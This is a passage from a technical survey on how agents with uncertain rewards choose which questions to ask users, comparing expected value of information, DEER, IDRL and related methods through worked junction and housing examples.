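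This can happen whenever an agent knows fairly well what to do in common situations but has little idea what to do in rare ones. In the driving task, AS's choices were better than random ones, so uncertainty and value must have been somewhat correlated.

Cohn offers a theoretical reason to use uncertainty as a guide. He proves that the expected policy loss is at most

(1 − e⁻ᴴ) × R × (V_max − V_min)

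where H is the highest entropy of the optimal action in any state, in nats, R is the number of reward functions, and the last factor is the range of possible values. If H is zero, the agent is certain to act optimally. Away from zero, the bound says little. In the two-junction example it is 0.5 × 4 × 10 = 20, although the agent can lose at most 10. An answer about K lowers the bound further than an answer about J, yet removes much less of the actual loss. With 1,000 reward functions, the bound is below the full range of values only if H is less than about 0.001 nats. It therefore gives no assurance that the best question will survive the filter.

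### Estimating value only as precisely as the choice requires

To choose a question, the agent needs to know which one has the highest EVOI, and rough estimates are often enough for that. *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2010) applies this idea to an agent that makes a series of costly measurements and then picks one item. The usual greedy algorithm recalculates every possible measurement's value after each result. The paper's algorithm keeps the old estimates and recalculates one only when a change in it could affect the next choice.

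The algorithm treats the error in each estimate as normally distributed with standard deviation ς. A new calculation resets ς to zero, and each later measurement adds a fixed amount to ς². Let d be the gap between an estimate and the highest one, or between the highest and the runner-up if the estimate is itself the highest. The net value of recalculating it is

W = (ς/√(2π)) exp(−d²/(2ς²)) − d Φ(−d/ς) − c

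where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and c is the cost of the calculation in units of reward. The algorithm recalculates the estimate with the highest W and continues until no W is positive. In effect, it chooses its own calculations by their value of information.

Suppose the agent knows that a question about J is worth 1.8 and has an old estimate of 0.5 for a question about K, with ς = 0.5. Recalculating the estimate for K is worth only 0.0007, before subtracting anything for the computation, because the question about K is unlikely to turn out to be worth more than the one about J. If the old estimate for K were 1.6, recalculating it would be worth 0.115, over 150 times as much.

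Tolpin and Shimony tested the algorithm on finding the peak of the Ackley function, a standard optimisation problem, and on choosing two settings for a classifier. On average over 100 runs, it greatly reduced computation time and lowered the reward only slightly. Even when it recalculated only a small fraction of the values at each step, it did better than choosing measurements at random.

The method assumes that the agent has already estimated every measurement's value, so it saves no work on the first choice. It works best when one result barely changes most of the other values. In the driving task, a single answer about tailgating can change the value of many questions, so the agent would have to recalculate more of them.

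An agent with a finite list of reward functions can also compute the value of perfect information with little extra work. It averages the stored optimal values under its belief and subtracts the value it expects without asking. The result is an upper bound on the EVOI of every question. In the two-junction example the bound is 2.3, so if the penalty for asking is larger than that, the agent doesn't need to evaluate any questions. If it has already found a question with an EVOI of 1.8, further search can gain at most 0.5.

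### What faster computers and planners change

The 3-second crossover reflects the hardware and software of 2011. On a computer that ran both methods ten times faster, it would fall at about 0.3 seconds. The planning problems for different answers are also independent, so 48 processors could evaluate 16 driving questions in roughly the time it takes to solve one planning problem.

Better planners can also reduce AS's 200-fold speed advantage. A planner that starts from the current solution may finish quickly if an answer barely changes the average reward. When rewards are linear in a few features, as in the driving task, the agent can store the expected total of each feature under every known policy. Evaluating a stored policy after an imagined answer then takes four multiplications. The value of the best stored policy is a quick estimate that never exceeds the true optimum, but it will be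 too low when the best policy is a compromise like the third road at K.

Faster computation also makes EMG more attractive relative to AS, because it shortens the time needed to choose a question but doesn't reduce the attention the user needs to answer it. Cohn and colleagues recommend EMG when questions place a heavy burden on the user, and AS when the burden is light and computation is limited. If the user needs ten seconds to watch a clip and answer, it is reasonable to spend a few more seconds choosing the clip.

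A faster planner does not give AS an estimate of its chosen question's value, which the agent needs to decide whether to ask at all. The agent can get this estimate by evaluating that one question with EMG, which requires solving one planning problem per answer. A faster planner also does not change the number of planning problems in a full search, which still doubles when the list of questions doubles. The driving task has infinitely many possible questions, so even a very fast planner can evaluate only a sample of them.

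## Finding a valuable question without evaluating every one

An agent that can't evaluate every question can work backwards from its own decision. It finds the few policies that would be most useful for the user to compare, then looks for a question that settles the comparison. This approach is based on a theorem about questions with a fixed number of answers.

### The best question with k answers

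A decision query asks the user to choose the best of k ways for the agent to behave. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) proves that some decision query has the highest EVOI among all questions with k possible answers. The theorem holds for every belief and every finite set of policies, provided the user answers decision queries truthfully.

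To see why, take any question q with k answers, and let πⱼ be the policy that the agent would adopt after answer j. The agent could instead ask which of these k policies the user prefers, and follow the one the user names. Under any given model ω, the original question leads the agent to one of the k policies, possibly at random if the user makes mistakes. Its expected value is therefore at most the value of the best of them:

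Σ Pr(q = j | ω) V(πⱼ, ω) ≤ maxᵢ V(πᵢ, ω)

The direct question achieves the right-hand side under every model, so it is at least as good on average.

The two-junction example has four policies, so there are six ways to offer the user two of them. In the best pairs, the two policies turn different ways at J, and offering one of these pairs is worth 1.8, the same as asking about J. By the theorem, no question with two answers can be worth more. A question with three answers can be worth up to 2.2, and one with four answers can be worth 2.3, as much as perfect information.

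The theorem limits the number of answers but does not account for how hard the question is to answer. Comparing two complete policies can take a user much longer than saying which way to turn at J.

Part of the result carries over to several questions, if the agent asks them all before it acts. A query tree is a plan for n questions in which each question may depend on the earlier answers. If every question has k answers, the tree has kⁿ possible sequences of answers, so it can do no better than a single question with kⁿ answers. The best such question asks the user to choose among kⁿ policies. The agent can get the same answer by dividing the policies into k groups, asking which group contains the best one, and repeating this within the chosen group until n questions have been asked. Cohn and colleagues call these decision-set queries, and prove that some tree of them is as good as any tree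 of k-answer questions.

Trees of ordinary decision queries can do worse. Suppose the user could rank four policies in any of the 24 possible orders, and the agent may ask two questions with two possible answers each. If each question compares one policy with another, the agent can rule out at most two of the four. If it first asks which pair contains the best policy, and then which policy in that pair is better, it always finds the best one.

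Questions about groups of policies are hard to answer unless the groups mean something to the user, as they do when policies are grouped by which way they turn at a junction. "Which way at J?" separates the two policies that turn left there from the two that turn right, and the question about K then identifies the best policy.

### Building the choice one option at a time

The theorem reduces the search to decision queries, but there can still be a great many of them. With 506 options, there are about 271 billion ways to offer the user five. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that the best set of options to ask about is also the best set to recommend. A recommendation set S is a shortlist from which the user takes one option, and its value is the expected value of the option the user takes:

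E[max V(u, ω) over the options u in S]

This value of selection is easier to compute than EVOI because the agent does not have to search for a better option after each answer. It can underestimate the value of some questions, but not the value of the best one.

An agent can also build the set greedily. It starts with the best option under its current belief, then repeatedly adds the option that raises the value of selection most. For five options out of 506, this takes about 2,500 evaluations. Each added option helps less as the set grows, a property called submodularity, so every step closes at least a fraction 1/k of the gap to the best set. If no option has a negative value, the greedy set therefore achieves at least

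1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ

of the best possible value of selection. This is 75% for k = 2 and 70% for k = 3, and it tends to 63% as k grows.

For example, suppose an agent can take one of three roads, and the user is equally likely to have preferences A, B or C:

| Road | Value under A | Value under B | Value under C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hill | 12 | 0 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Coast | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3.67 |

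The greedy method starts with the main road. Adding the hill road raises the value of selection to (12 + 6 + 6)/3 = 8, while adding the coast road raises it only to 7.67, so the agent asks "Main or hill?" The best pair is hill and coast, with a value of (12 + 11 + 5)/3 = 9.33. The greedy pair has 86% of that value, well above the guarantee.

The greedy question achieves a smaller share of the EVOI. The agent already expects 6 without asking, so the greedy question adds 2, which is 60% of the 3.33 that the best question adds. Cohn and colleagues state the 75% guarantee for EVOI itself, but this example shows that it holds only for the value of selection. The first greedy step picks the road that the agent would have taken anyway, so only the other k − 1 steps can add to the EVOI. The guarantee for EVOI is then 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ⁻¹, which is 50% for k = 2 and rises toward 63% as k grows.

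The value of selection can underestimate a question. For "Main or coast?" it is 7.67, but the question's EVOI is 3.33, as high as any two-answer question's. A user who answers "main" must have preference A or C, and for these two the hill road is worth 8.5 on average, so the agent takes the hill road instead of the main road. Replacing each option with the agent's best decision after the user names it turns "Main or coast?" into "Hill or coast?"

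*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) repeats this replacement to improve a set quickly. If the user answers truthfully, this never makes a question worse, but it can stop before reaching the best one. For example, it leaves "Main or hill?" unchanged, because the agent would take whichever road the user named.

They also examine users who make mistakes. If the user picks each inferior option with the same small probability, the best recommendation set of at most k options is still the best set of that size to ask about. If errors follow the exponential formula used for action queries, the best set for a truthful user is still nearly the best one to ask about. With two options, the errors reduce the value of selection by at most 0.28/α, because most of this user's mistakes lose little value. For α = 1 the limit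 is 0.28, but for the careless user with α = 0.2 it is 1.4, a large share of the 1.8 that a truthful answer about J is worth.

### Choosing among policies

In an MDP, even the greedy method has too many options to check one by one. A grid of 150 squares with three possible moves in each has more than 10⁷¹ policies. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, find each addition by optimisation instead. Given the policies already in the query, they look for the policy π that maximises

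Σ P(r) max(V(π, r) − B(r), 0)

where the sum runs over the candidate reward functions r, and B(r) is the value under r of the best policy already in the query. A new policy earns credit where it beats the existing ones and loses nothing where it does not, because the user would then choose another.

The method describes a policy by how often the agent expects to take each action in each state, which makes the policy's value linear in those frequencies. It adds a yes-or-no variable for each reward function to record whether the new policy's improvement counts under that function. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and the agent solves one for each policy it adds.

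In the two-junction example, the first policy turns left at both junctions. A policy that turns right at J and left at K then adds 9 under each of the two reward functions that favour right at J. Each has probability 0.1, so the total is 1.8, as before. This policy is also optimal for the average of those two reward functions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, every policy in the best recommendation set is optimal for the average of some subset of the candidates.

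The time to solve each program can grow exponentially with the number of reward functions, so the method suits an agent with ten candidate reward functions better than one with 1,000, as in Cohn's driving task.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 30 grid scattered with rocks. A robot starts at the southern edge and moves north, north-east or north-west, with a 5% chance at each step of moving in a random one of these directions. Each candidate reward function gives a positive reward for a different group of rocks and −1 for all other rocks. In the first of three settings, the positive reward was 1 under every candidate. In the second, it was 2 under half of them. In the third, it was 5 under one candidate and 1 under the rest.

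With ten candidates and two policies per question, the greedy question had an EVOI close to that of the best policy query, and the robot found it much faster. The greedy question always beat the best of ten randomly generated policy queries. In the third setting it matched the optimum and beat the best of 50 random queries, because a random query seldom included a policy that collected the rocks worth 5.

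### When the user cannot answer the ideal question

Few people could compare two policies for a whole grid. Cohn considers an agent that may ask only questions from a given list, which he calls askable questions. In his method, Directed Expected Entropy Reduction (DEER), the agent first finds the best decision query d∗, whether or not it is askable. It then asks the askable question q that minimises H(d∗ | q), the expected entropy of the answer to d∗ after the user answers q.

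All the planning happens in the first step, so a longer list of askable questions doesn't require more planning. The second step can use the two equal forms of information gain to save further work. The agent computes its belief after each of the k answers to d∗ once, then checks how well each belief predicts the answers to every askable question.

Suppose the user cannot judge junction J from a map but can answer truthfully about a similar junction in a video clip. There is a 95% chance that the user prefers the same direction at both. The user can also answer truthfully about K. The ideal two-answer question amounts to asking about J. Showing the clip would leave 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the answer to that ideal question, while asking about K would leave all 0.72 bits, so DEER shows the clip. The clip has an EVOI of 9 × (0.95 − 0.8) = 1.35, compared with 0.5 for the question about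 K.

Cohn proves that the EVOI lost by asking q instead of d∗ is at most

(1 − e^(−H(d∗ | q))) × (V_max − V_min)

with the entropy in nats and V_max − V_min the range of possible values. After hearing the answer to q, the agent could simply follow whichever of the k policies the user would most probably have chosen. If the remaining entropy is h, that policy has a probability of at least e⁻ʰ, because a distribution with no likely value would have a higher entropy. The agent is therefore wrong with a probability of at most 1 − e⁻ʰ, and a mistake costs at most the whole range of values. Averaging over the answers to q gives the bound. Since no askable question can be worth more than d∗, the same bound limits how far DEER falls short of the best question on the list.

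For the video clip, the bound is about 1.5 and the actual loss is 0.45. For the question about K, the bound is 3.9, which is uninformative because the ideal question is worth only 1.8. In this example, the bound is informative only if the remaining entropy is below about 0.29 bits.

If the agent builds d∗ greedily, it can lose more, because with two answers the greedy query may have only half the EVOI of the best one. The bound for DEER must then also include that shortfall.

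A question can be valuable even if it concerns options the agent would never choose. In one of Cohn's examples, an agent recommends one of six homes but can ask about only four of them. It knows the user's price range but not whether the user wants to live in a gated community. Its two best candidates differ only in whether they are in a gated community, and it cannot ask about either. Two of the homes it can ask about are too expensive but differ in the same way, so the agent's best option is to ask the user to choose between those two. DEER finds this question because its answer also answers the ideal question, which compares the two best candidates. By contrast, Viappiani and Boutilier show that when an agent can ask about every option it might recommend, it gains nothing from asking a truthful user about options it could not recommend.

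Zhang and colleagues use Cohn's second step to turn policy queries into questions about short trajectories. The robot shows k trajectories from the same starting square, and the user picks the one closest to what they would do. The robot generates the trajectories from policies that suit different answers to the ideal query and looks for a starting square from which the user's choice would reveal most about their answer to that query.

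They compared this method with Wilson and colleagues' two criteria, expected belief change and query by disagreement, on 40 random arrangements of rocks. With two trajectories per question, the new method had the highest EVOI. Its lead was greater when some rewards were larger than others, because the other two criteria are designed to distinguish all the reward functions, including those whose differences hardly affect the robot's reward. The lead shrank as the number of trajectories approached the number of reward functions, since almost any question with that many answers identifies the user's preferences. The method also took longer, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that a simpler and more informative question may be worth a few extra seconds.

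In a driving task with five types of driver, the projected trajectory question did as well as the greedy policy query. One type wanted to hit other cars, and the valuable question separated that driver from the rest. Query by disagreement instead compared a driver who kept to the left lane with one who kept to the right, because their paths were furthest apart. In all these experiments, the simulated users made no mistakes, and the robot had an exact model of how they chose.

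### Reducing uncertainty about the right thing

Cohn compares DEER with Maximum Expected Decision Entropy Reduction (MEDER), which selects the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the best option overall. MEDER has the same second step as DEER, but its target is the answer to a question that offers the user every option at once. In the video example, the clip removes 0.49 bits of uncertainty about the best policy, and the question about K removes 1 bit. MEDER therefore selects the question about K, even though the clip is worth nearly three times as much.

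The same bound applies to MEDER, with the entropy of the best option in place of H(d∗ | q), but it is usually much weaker. If 15 options are equally likely to be best, the entropy is 3.9 bits, and a question with two answers can remove at most one bit. The bound then allows a loss of 87% of the range of values. DEER's target has at most one bit of entropy when k = 2, so a single answer can determine it.

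To compare the methods in practice, Cohn treated each suburb in a dataset of 506 Boston suburbs as a housing option described by 14 statistics. An option's value to the user was a weighted sum of its statistics. The agent did not know the weights. It began with an independent normal distribution for each weight, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and approximated these distributions with 300 samples. It could ask the user to choose between two options before recommending one, but the options it could ask about were not necessarily those it could recommend. Cohn gives the example of a user moving from Chicago to Boston who can compare homes in Chicago but doesn't yet know Boston well enough to compare homes there.

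In the first experiment, the agent could recommend any one of 15 randomly drawn options and ask about pairs from a separate random draw. Cohn varied the size of the second draw and averaged the results over 300 trials. DEER's questions had a higher EVOI than those chosen by MEDER, at random, or by a shortcut that assumed the agent had to recommend one of the askable options. DEER did not outperform an exhaustive search of the askable questions. The ideal query had an average EVOI of 0.9, well above that of the best askable question. DEER therefore did well even though the askable questions seldom included a close match for its target.

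Cohn designed later experiments to find where DEER fails. In one, he scaled down two of the statistics in the options the agent could ask about, so that the user's answers revealed less about the corresponding weights. He also added two specially built risky options to those the agent could recommend. He concludes that DEER can do worse relative to the other methods under two conditions. The first is when some decision queries have a close match on the list and others do not, because DEER chooses its target without checking for a match. The second is when the ideal query is worth far more than any query the agent can ask.

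Entropy works as a stand-in for value in DEER because the agent has already used EVOI to choose which uncertainty to measure. Removing all of that uncertainty is guaranteed to deliver the full value of the ideal query. The guarantee doesn't hold when only part of the uncertainty is removed, because entropy doesn't measure how harmful each mistake would be.

In the three-road example, the ideal question is "Hill or coast?", and a user with preference A or C would answer "hill". Suppose the agent can ask only "Do you have preference A?" or "Do you have preference C?". Either question leaves an average of 0.67 bits of uncertainty about how the user would answer the ideal question, so DEER ranks them equally. But asking about A has an EVOI of 2, because the agent takes the hill road after "yes" and gets 12. Asking about C has an EVOI of zero, because no road is better than the main road after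 either answer.

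## Uncertainty measures aimed at the decision

DEER measures uncertainty about a question that the agent has already chosen by EVOI. Other methods skip that planning step and measure information about a different quantity, one that reflects how likely the agent is to reach a state, how bad a mistake there would be, or both. Plain information gain about the optimal policy accounts for neither and favours the question about K.

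### Information about the route the agent will take

In *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that knows the rewards but not the transitions. The agent can query any state and action and observe one resulting next state, usually from a simulator. These queries can be slow. In nuclear fusion research, for example, simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take an hour.

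Reducing the entropy of the optimal policy would give equal weight to every state, even those the policy never visits. Mehta and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the optimal trajectory τ∗, the sequence of states that the optimal policy would pass through from the start. Querying action a in state s has the score

IG(s, a; τ∗) = H(τ∗) − E[H(τ∗ | s′)]

where s′ is the next state that the agent will observe. To estimate this, the agent draws 15 possible transition functions from its belief and plans a trajectory through each. It then reverses the roles of query and target, as in the second form of information gain. For each of 1,000 candidate queries, it calculates how much less uncertain the next state would be if it knew the optimal trajectory.

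The same quantity applies to questions about preferences. In the two-junction example, the optimal trajectory goes left at J with probability 0.72, right at J with probability 0.18, and each way at K with probability 0.05. Its entropy is 1.22 bits, of which 0.47 bits come from the chance event that sends the agent to J or K. No question about preferences can remove those 0.47 bits. An answer about J removes 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65 bits and an answer about K removes 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 bits, so the agent asks about J.

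Trajectory information thus accounts for reach but not for how much the options differ in value. If the two directions at J differed in value by only 0.1, the question about J would be worth 0.018 and the question about K would still be worth 0.5. The scores would stay at 0.65 for J and 0.10 for K, so the agent would ask about J when it should ask about K.

Mehta and colleagues tested the method on five control problems. One comparison method queried the transition it was least certain about, which is close to plain information gain about the transitions. Another used the same kind of model but collected data by following its current plan. The table gives the median number of observations each method needed, over five runs, to perform as well as a planner that knew the true transitions.

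| Problem | Trajectory information | Most uncertain transition | Following the current plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path between lava pools | 11 | 41 | 41 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 16 | 46 | 46 |
| Pole on a cart | 91 | 121 | 161 |
| Plasma pressure control | 96 | Not solved | 36 |
| Robot arm | 251 | Not solved | 751 |

In one run on the robot arm, the agent that queried the most uncertain transitions predicted randomly chosen transitions better, but it never learned to control the arm. The agent using trajectory information predicted better in the places its planner considered. The plasma problem is the exception, where following the current plan needed far fewer observations. Following the plan also gathers data near the agent's route, but without computing any information gain.

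On a 24-core machine, choosing one query took about 15 to 19 seconds in the plasma problem and 4 to 7 minutes in the robot arm problem. Much of this time goes into planning for the 15 sampled transition functions, but that planning can be rough. When Mehta and colleagues reduced the planner's search effort on the samples, performance barely changed until they cut the search for the robot arm to a single round.

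### Information about the difference in value

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) reject choosing the query that gives the most information about which policy is optimal, because the agent would have to keep track of a distribution over all policies and would use queries to distinguish between policies that are almost equally good.

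Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), measures uncertainty about the difference in value between two policies. The agent first draws several reward functions from its belief and finds the optimal policy for each. These policies are its candidates. Let G(π) be the value of policy π from the start, which is uncertain because the rewards are. IDRL then takes two steps:

1. Find the two candidates π₁ and π₂ for which G(π₁) − G(π₂) has the highest entropy.
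2. Ask the question with the highest information gain about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person and has time for only a few moves. Both of its plausible routes pass a cherry and neither passes a pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, where the routes differ.

In the junction example, the query IDRL chooses depends on how the agent represents its belief. The two policies whose difference in value has the highest entropy take opposite turns at both junctions. Under the example's four reward functions, this difference is 10, 8, −8 or −10. Entropy ignores how far apart these values are, so an answer about J still provides 0.72 bits and an answer about K provides 1 bit, and the agent asks about K.

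In their implementations, Lindner and colleagues use a normal distribution for the belief about rewards. The entropy of a normal distribution increases with its variance, so the second step amounts to asking the question that leaves the least variance in the difference. In the junction example, the initial variance is 52.84. An answer about J removes 9² × 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 51.84 of it, and an answer about K removes 1. Under this rule, the agent asks about J, because variance depends on both reach and stakes.

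However, variance grows with the square of the stakes, unlike EVOI. An agent that is 98% sure about J would expect to gain 0.18 from asking about it and 0.5 from asking about K. The variance at J would still be 6.4, so an agent choosing by variance would ask about J if its candidate policies included one that turns right there.

Drawing candidates from the belief offers some protection, because an agent that is 98% sure rarely draws such a policy. But it can cause the agent to miss a good question. With the original belief of 0.8 and only three draws, there is a 51% chance that every candidate turns left at J, in which case the agent cannot recognise the value of asking about J.

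Lindner and colleagues compared IDRL with plain information gain about the reward in a simulated corridor, where a robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of the robot's behaviour. After 20 ratings, the policy loss of a swimming robot was 2.4 with IDRL, 13.3 with plain information gain and 11.8 with random queries. For a four-legged robot, the losses were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. IDRL's queries first covered clips close to the robot's starting point and moved on as the policy improved, while the other methods' queries were spread over the whole corridor. The reward function learned with IDRL was not necessarily more accurate overall.

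IDRL's advantage was smaller in other tests. In a simple driving task, it did only slightly better than plain information gain. On a set of standard simulated robots, with 1,400 comparisons each, a neural-network version learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few robots.

IDRL took about 40 hours in the corridor, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the other methods. Most of that time went into updating the candidate policies. Computing them just once, at the start, reduced the time to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one. It also raised their policy losses to 7.6 and 12, though both were still lower than with plain information gain. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that training several policies to select queries does not scale to tasks where training an agent takes a lot of computation.

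### Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Another way to avoid useless questions is to treat reward functions that lead to the same behaviour as equivalent. Which ones count as equivalent depends on the range of tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every task. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works within a single MDP and groups together all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Two reward functions that differ only in the toll before the junctions are equivalent in the second sense, but their optimal policies could differ in a task that adds a bypass round the toll gate.

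Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide what counts as similar. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when reward functions w and w′ agree on whatever matters. The agent then asks the question after which two reward functions, drawn independently from its updated belief, should agree most. The score of a question is

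Σ E[Pr(q = j | w) Pr(q = j | w′) f(w, w′)] / Pr(q = j)

where the sum runs over the answers j, and w and w′ are independent draws from the belief before the question. One set of samples therefore serves for every question, and the agent needs no new planning unless f itself requires it. Plain information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated probability of w.

The choice of f determines which question the agent asks at the junctions. The table shows how much a truthful answer raises expected agreement under three simple choices of f.

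| What f compares | Rise after asking about J | Rise after asking about K |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the two optimal policies are identical | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| The share of journeys on which they turn the same way | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Minus the value lost by following one policy when the other is right | 2.88 | 0.50 |

The first choice includes neither reach nor stakes, the second includes only reach, and the third includes both. The second and third lead the agent to ask about J.

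Even the third measure differs from EVOI, because it compares two random draws, whereas EVOI assumes the agent will act on its whole belief. Two draws disagree about a junction with probability 2p(1 − p), but the agent's best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). If the agent were 96% sure about J, the score would be 0.69 for the question about J and 0.5 for the one about K. The EVOIs are 0.36 and 0.5, so the agent would ask about J even though asking about K has the higher EVOI.

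Comparing pairs also overlooks compromises. Suppose K has a third road worth 9.9 whichever direction the user prefers. The agent would take that road without asking, so the question about K is worth only 0.01. The third road is not optimal under any single reward function, so the score stays at 0.5. An agent that is 98% sure about J would therefore ask about K, although a question about J is worth 0.18.

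Ellis and colleagues tested three functions, none of which measures lost value directly. One compares the probabilities that two reward functions assign to answers on a set of test comparisons. Another compares how the two reward functions rank a set of trajectories. The third is EPIC, an established distance between reward functions that is unaffected by changes that cannot alter the optimal policy.

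With the first of these, the test set determines how much each junction counts. Under the exponential answer model, a disagreement about a comparison lowers f in proportion to the difference in reward between the two trajectories, so f accounts for the stakes. It accounts for reach only through the mix of test comparisons. If the set has nine comparisons at J for every one at K, matching the ratio of journeys, the agent asks about J, but if it has one at each junction, the agent asks about K. Ellis and colleagues advise choosing a test set that represents the environment where the agent will use the learned reward.

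In experiments by Ellis and colleagues, the agent learned a reward from a simulated user's answers in one setting and had to use it in another. For example, it learned where one robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, then applied this to a different arm. In another test, it learned about writing quality from a forum of questions for vets and applied it to a philosophy forum. Their method beat plain information gain on measures of agreement by up to 85%. On the forum task, the version based on answer probabilities did better than the ranking version, even at matching rankings. They suggest that choosing one question at a time may explain this.

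These results show that an agent benefits from knowing where it will use the reward. The experiments measured agreement between reward functions rather than policy loss, so they don't establish how much reward the agent gained.

Ellis and colleagues also discuss an earlier method by Wilde and colleagues that uses lost value directly. It finds two reward functions that are both fairly probable and would cause a large loss if the agent confused them. The user then chooses between the best trajectory for each. If the method is applied to complete policies in the two-junction example, the user chooses between two that turn in opposite directions at both junctions. The choice reveals the preference at J, so this is one of the best two-answer questions. Ellis and colleagues see the method's main practical problem as the need to optimise a trajectory for any reward function under consideration.

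### Paying for information with reward

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent that acts repeatedly and learns from the results. Like the agents that use VPI, it has no user to ask and pays for information by giving up reward. In each round, information-directed sampling chooses the probabilities π of taking each action that minimise

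Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

where Δ(π) is the reward the agent expects to lose in this round compared with the best action, and g(π) is the information gain about which action is best.

In one of their examples, a familiar action succeeds half the time. A new action succeeds 75% of the time if it is good and 25% of the time if it is bad. Suppose the agent believes it is good with probability 0.2. The familiar action then has an expected loss of 0.05 and provides no information, while the new one has an expected loss of 0.20 and provides 0.123 bits. If the agent tries the new action with probability x, the ratio is

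(0.05 + 0.15x)² / 0.123x

This is lowest at x = 1/3, so the agent tries the new action a third of the time.

An agent that values only the effect of a single result would never try the new action. One success raises the action's expected success rate from 0.35 to 0.46, which is still below 0.5. No single result can therefore change the agent's choice, so the one-step value of information is zero. Two successes in a row would raise the rate to 0.60. By never experimenting, the agent loses 0.05 per round on average, or 50 over 1,000 rounds.

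For information-directed sampling, Russo and Van Roy prove that the expected total loss over T rounds is at most

√(λHT)

where λ is an upper limit on the ratio and H is the initial entropy of the best action in nats. With two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is at most 1. H is 0.50 in the example, which limits the loss over 1,000 rounds to about 22.

The difference can be larger when one action can test many possibilities together. In another example, the agent searches for one correct item among d and can test any group of them. A safe alternative always gives a reward of 0.5, and a group that contains the correct item gives a reward of 1 divided by its size. Only testing a single item can immediately improve on the safe alternative, so an agent that chooses by one-step value will test items one at a time. Information-directed sampling tests half the remaining items in each round.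 With 1,024 items, it needs 10 rounds, while testing one item at a time takes about 500 on average.

An agent's queries also depend on what it seeks information about. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display all its products and let the customer choose a favourite. Showing everything is always optimal, but an agent rewarded for learning the customer's full ranking would hide the favourite to find out what comes second. An agent that measures information about the best display has nothing to learn, because it already knows that showing everything is optimal.

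The ratio is less useful for an agent that asks all its questions before acting. If asking carries no penalty, Δ is zero for every question, so the ratio cannot rank them. If every question carries the same penalty, the one with the highest information gain about the optimal policy has the lowest ratio, and at the junctions this is the question about K.

The junction example fits the ratio better if the agent makes the journey many times, asks one question before each trip and never sees its reward. On the first trip, it expects to lose 0.5 if it asks about J and 1.8 if it asks about K. The ratios are 0.5²/0.72 = 0.35 and 1.8²/1 = 3.24, so it asks about J. If it were 93% sure about J, it would ask about K first, even though the answer about J would save 0.63 on that trip and the answer about K only 0.5. Over many trips, it gives up 0.13 once in return for more information. But the ratio does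 not depend on how many trips remain, so the agent would give up the same amount on a last trip, when the extra information is no longer useful.

### Training a network to choose valuable questions

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, score an experiment by the expected rise in the utility of the best final decision, without using an information measure. This is EVOI with experiments in place of questions. Calculating it for every possible experiment would be slow, so they train a neural network to choose the experiment.

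The network has one output that predicts the results of experiments and another that proposes the next experiment. It trains on many simulated problems. After each simulated result, the training procedure uses the network's predictions to estimate how much the best decision has improved. It rewards the network for that improvement and, with a discount, for later ones. A trained network can then propose an experiment in a single pass, without planning for each possible result.

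One test imitated a doctor who can look up the outcomes of past patients before choosing one of four treatments for a new patient. Over 100 simulated patients, the network led to the correct treatment significantly more often than five other methods, including one that chose the record expected to give the most information about the best treatment. A second test was to find the three best settings for a machine-learning program within 50 trials. The network again did best on all four groups of problems, and its lead was clearest in the first 10 trials.

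The treatment test does not isolate the effect of the criterion, because some of the network's advantage may come from its training. The network had trained on many similar problems, while the other methods fitted a statistical model to each problem separately. It had also learned to consider later queries.

Training requires a lot of data and computing time, and the network learns to plan for a fixed number of experiments. Its choices also depend on its own predictions, so if these are overconfident, an experiment can look more useful than it is, and the network will learn to prefer it.

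A well-trained network for the two-junction example would select the query about J, because its simulated journeys would reflect both reach and stakes. If a road closure later sent 90% of journeys to K, the query about K would become the better one. An agent that calculates EVOI would only have to update the reach probabilities to switch to K. The network would keep selecting the query about J unless its inputs included the closure and its training had covered similar cases.

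## Why the best next question may not begin the best sequence

An agent that may ask several questions can recompute EVOI after each answer. Heckerman and colleagues point out that this greedy procedure values each question as if it were the last, even though the agent may then ask another. This inconsistency is often harmless, but it can make the agent ignore questions that are valuable only together with others.

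### The exact value of several questions

Let Vₙ(ψ) be the highest expected value the agent can reach from belief ψ if it may ask n more questions before it acts. With no questions left it follows its Bayes-optimal policy, so V₀(ψ) = V∗(ψ). For n of 1 or more,

Vₙ(ψ) = max over q of Σ Pr(q = j) Vₙ₋₁(ψ | q = j)

When n = 1, the best question is the one with the highest EVOI. When n is larger, a question's value also depends on how much more useful it makes later questions.

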